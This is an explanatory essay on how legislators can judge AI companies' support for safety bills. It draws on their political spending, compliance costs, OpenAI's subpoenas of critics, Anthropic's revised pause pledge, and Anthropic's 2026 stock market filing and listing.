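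Bruce Yandle, a former executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, gave the best-known account of how self-interest and principle combine. In his story, Baptists want limits on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same limits because they sell alcohol illegally (Ballotpedia, *Bootleggers and Baptists*). The Baptists make the law respectable, and the bootleggers profit from it. Yandle concluded that industry and labour wanted "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek, 2025).

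In criticizing the summer's proposals, Sacks in effect accused Anthropic of being a bootlegger. The company could be both bootlegger and Baptist, since its founders may sincerely fear catastrophe and also benefit if competitors have to match its spending on safety. Opponents of regulation form similar coalitions. Start-ups worried about losing open-weight models gave respectability to a campaign against SB 1047 that also served the interests of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. In either case, a bootlegger's involvement does not prove the Baptists wrong, so a legislator should judge the Baptists' arguments on their merits.

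### How far an endorsement should move an estimate

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill would do more good than harm, and then a company endorses it. How much her estimate should change depends on how often that company endorses good bills and how often it endorses bad ones. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Endorses good bills | Endorses bad bills | Chance the bill is good if it endorses | Chance if it does not |
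| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy-going company | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Selective company | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

Suppose there are 100 good bills and 100 bad ones. The easy-going company endorses 70 of the good bills and 50 of the bad, so 70 of its 120 endorsements (58%) are for good bills. The selective company endorses 40 good bills and 10 bad ones, so 40 of its 50 endorsements (80%) are for good bills. The selective company endorses fewer good bills, but its endorsement is stronger evidence that a bill is good because it rarely endorses a bad one.

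A second endorsement adds information only if the second company judged the bill for itself. If two easy-going companies decide independently, they will both endorse 49 of the good bills and 25 of the bad ones, so their joint support raises the estimated chance that a bill is good from 58% to 66%. If the second company copies the first, the estimate stays at 58%. SB 1047's opponents were closer to the second case, because they cited one another.

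Nobody can calculate these rates for a real company, because there have been only a handful of frontier safety bills and nobody knows yet which were good. But a legislator can still ask whether a company would have endorsed a bill even if it were bad. It probably would have if the bill requires only what the company already does, because the company then gives up almost nothing by endorsing it. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, largely required what Anthropic was already doing.

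### What compliance costs

Few independent estimates of what frontier safety laws cost developers have been published. Khan pointed out that OpenAI's blueprint did not settle who would pay for compliance.

Anthropic disclosed that it had about 5,300 employees and revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with the state laws took 50 full-time employees at $1 million each and $5 million in audit fees. The total of $55 million would be about 0.16% of Anthropic's revenue, but about 11% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws. A smaller developer would probably need fewer people, but some of the work, such as writing a framework, does not shrink in proportion to revenue. When a large developer calls a burden manageable, a legislator should therefore ask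 whether the smallest company the bill covers could manage it too.

Delay could cost a company much more than paperwork. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If a rule delayed a new model and reduced one quarter's revenue by 5% (another invented figure), the company would lose $840 million, about fifteen times the compliance cost in the first example. Amodei's support for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is therefore stronger evidence of what Anthropic would accept than the company's support for SB 53, provided Anthropic actually lobbies for the waiting period.

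How much a bill costs companies also depends on its subject. Khan noted that OpenAI's blueprint defines safety as the prevention of catastrophes and leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, where rules impose continuing costs on companies that sell products. She called this defensible, because that is where the catastrophic risk lies, but convenient. A developer can sincerely support catastrophic risk laws and still resist rules that would cost it more.

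### Political money and the campaign against Alex Bores

Political spending costs more than a letter, so it can help show which outcomes a company or its leaders really want. Leading the Future, which favors lighter rules, and Public First, which favors stricter ones, both spent heavily on the 2026 elections. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back.

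The table draws on *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit), *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026). Some of the money appears twice, as donations to the networks and as the networks' spending.

| Donor or network | Amount | Where the money went |
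| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 candidates for Congress, many in safe seats |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Candidates who favour stricter AI regulation |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116 million | Mainly Republicans |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | Mainly Republican campaigns |
| Anthropic | At least $20 million | A nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that it not fund elections |
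| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First |

The hardest spending to reconcile with a company's words came in June. OpenAI's blueprint that month treated New York's RAISE Act as a model for Congress. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president had helped to fund, was meanwhile helping to defeat the law's sponsor, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary for the US House. It put $8 million into the race, according to NDTV Profit, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. (Sledge, using federal records, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million.)

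OpenAI says in its defence that this was not its money. NOTUS reports that Brockman and his wife each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025. News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* reports that he also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Brockman has said he donated to support American innovation. Leading the Future's network also had other large donors. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argued after the election that AI regulation needs a broad coalition because it needs 60 votes in the Senate.

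A preference for federal over state law doesn't easily explain the campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress and could have helped enact the state law's contents there. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments in 2024 and now works for the advocacy group Encode, asked OpenAI to stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Goldman also reports that people consider Lehane a force behind the network. OpenAI's employees evidently did not see a clear separation between the company and the network either. Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million after many of them objected to the campaign against Bores.

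Anthropic's donations match its public statements more closely. The company favours stricter rules than Leading the Future does, and it funded a group that campaigns for them. Anthropic barred the group from using the gift for elections, but this has limited effect because the gift can pay for other work and free other donors' money for campaigns. Axios reports that Anthropic's executives and employees also gave much of the $3.4 million that one Public First committee raised in the second quarter. This consistency is evidence that Anthropic wants the laws it endorses, but it doesn't show whether the company wants them for the public's sake or its own, because either motive would justify the donation.

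Meta's spending also matches its public position. In 2025 the company set up one political committee for California and another for races in other states. Brian Rice, a vice president of public policy, said at the time that California's regulatory environment could stifle innovation and block progress in AI. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it, but a legislator would have predicted the company's conduct better from its spending than from that statement.

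The records contain less information about the other developers. Hassabis did not write on Google's behalf, so his plan doesn't contradict the company's reported lobbying for the freeze. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, according to NDTV Profit. He also owns car, rocket and social media companies, so his donations reveal little about his views on AI safety bills.

The money also did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents on the Bores race and lost, although it helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to the US House. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thought that Leading the Future mainly wanted to frighten legislators away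 from AI regulation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If so, its effect would be difficult to measure, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which supported the bill, as part of its lawsuit with Musk. It also subpoenaed other nonprofit critics. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for documents, including his private messages with California legislators. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

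Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had raised legitimate questions by taking Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funders. Encode denied that Musk was paying for its work.

A company that suspects its opponent of secretly financing a supposedly independent group has a fair reason to ask about the group's funding. That reason does not easily justify demanding the group's messages with legislators about a bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, such a demand could discourage a small organisation from speaking, because answering it takes lawyers and time. Legislators would then hear less from the people best able to point out what a company's letter leaves out. OpenAI had no registered position on SB 53, so its public record on the bill did not show the dispute.

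### Anthropic's change to its own pledge

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while others raced ahead.

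The explanation is reasonable if the competitors would have built equally dangerous models anyway. But Anthropic already had those competitors when it made the promise, and it had used its policy for years as evidence that it could be trusted with dangerous technology. When it endorsed SB 53, it also warned that competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety, and five months later it cut back on its own commitment.

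SB 53 did not prevent the change, because it requires developers to explain significant changes to their frameworks but still lets them make those changes. A legislator who had relied on Anthropic's 2025 description of its own practices would have passed a law that required the company to publish those practices but not to keep its pledge to pause.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it. The State of AI argues that this liability distinguishes the filing from Anthropic's earlier warnings about AI, which had little downside for the company and helped set it apart from competitors.

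The filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is weak evidence that the company's leaders mean what they say. Investors are more likely to sue over a danger that a company left out than over one it exaggerated, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

Anthropic's statements about its plans are more useful. In thezvi's reading, the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would take the other steps towards slowing down only with the rest of the industry. It also told investors that its business depended on using AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. A month later, Amodei asked for a law to slow that process down.

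The two positions are compatible, because a company can believe it has to race until a law restrains everyone. The filing strengthens Amodei's case for a law, since it shows how little a legislator should expect from voluntary restraint. thezvi thought the company was understating what it would sacrifice for safety, and Anthropic's later decision to postpone training by at least six weeks suggests it would slow down a little on its own.

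*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. The company expected to continue its advocacy anyway. A legislator can give a statement more weight when the company risks provoking the government by making it. However, one dispute that Anthropic listed, over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, concerned limits on the military use of Claude, not safety bills.

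### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) estimates that the seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth about $150 billion at the offer price. A 1% change in the share price therefore changes the value of their combined stake by about $1.5 billion, while the largest fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. For Amodei personally, a bill's effect on Anthropic's competitive position matters far more than the cost of complying with it.

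A strict law might lower Anthropic's share price, since Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) mentions investors' fears of a regulatory crackdown by the new Congress. But a law that held back Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic might raise it. Amodei proposed his five principles eleven days after the listing, but he had already called for a slower pace in September, when investors could still take it into account. That weakens any criticism that he waited until the company had its money.

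Outside shareholders would have trouble forcing him to stop. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Pressure is more likely to be indirect. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts difficult calls with investors if OpenAI releases a better model while Anthropic is being careful. Employees who own shares would also notice the share price.

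A stock market listing also lets legislators check a company's claims against what it tells investors. A public company has to publish its results every quarter and disclose serious threats to its business. If Anthropic told a committee that an audit rule would be ruinous but did not mention the rule to its shareholders, the committee's staff could find the omission in its filings. They cannot yet do this with OpenAI, which does not expect to go public until 2027.
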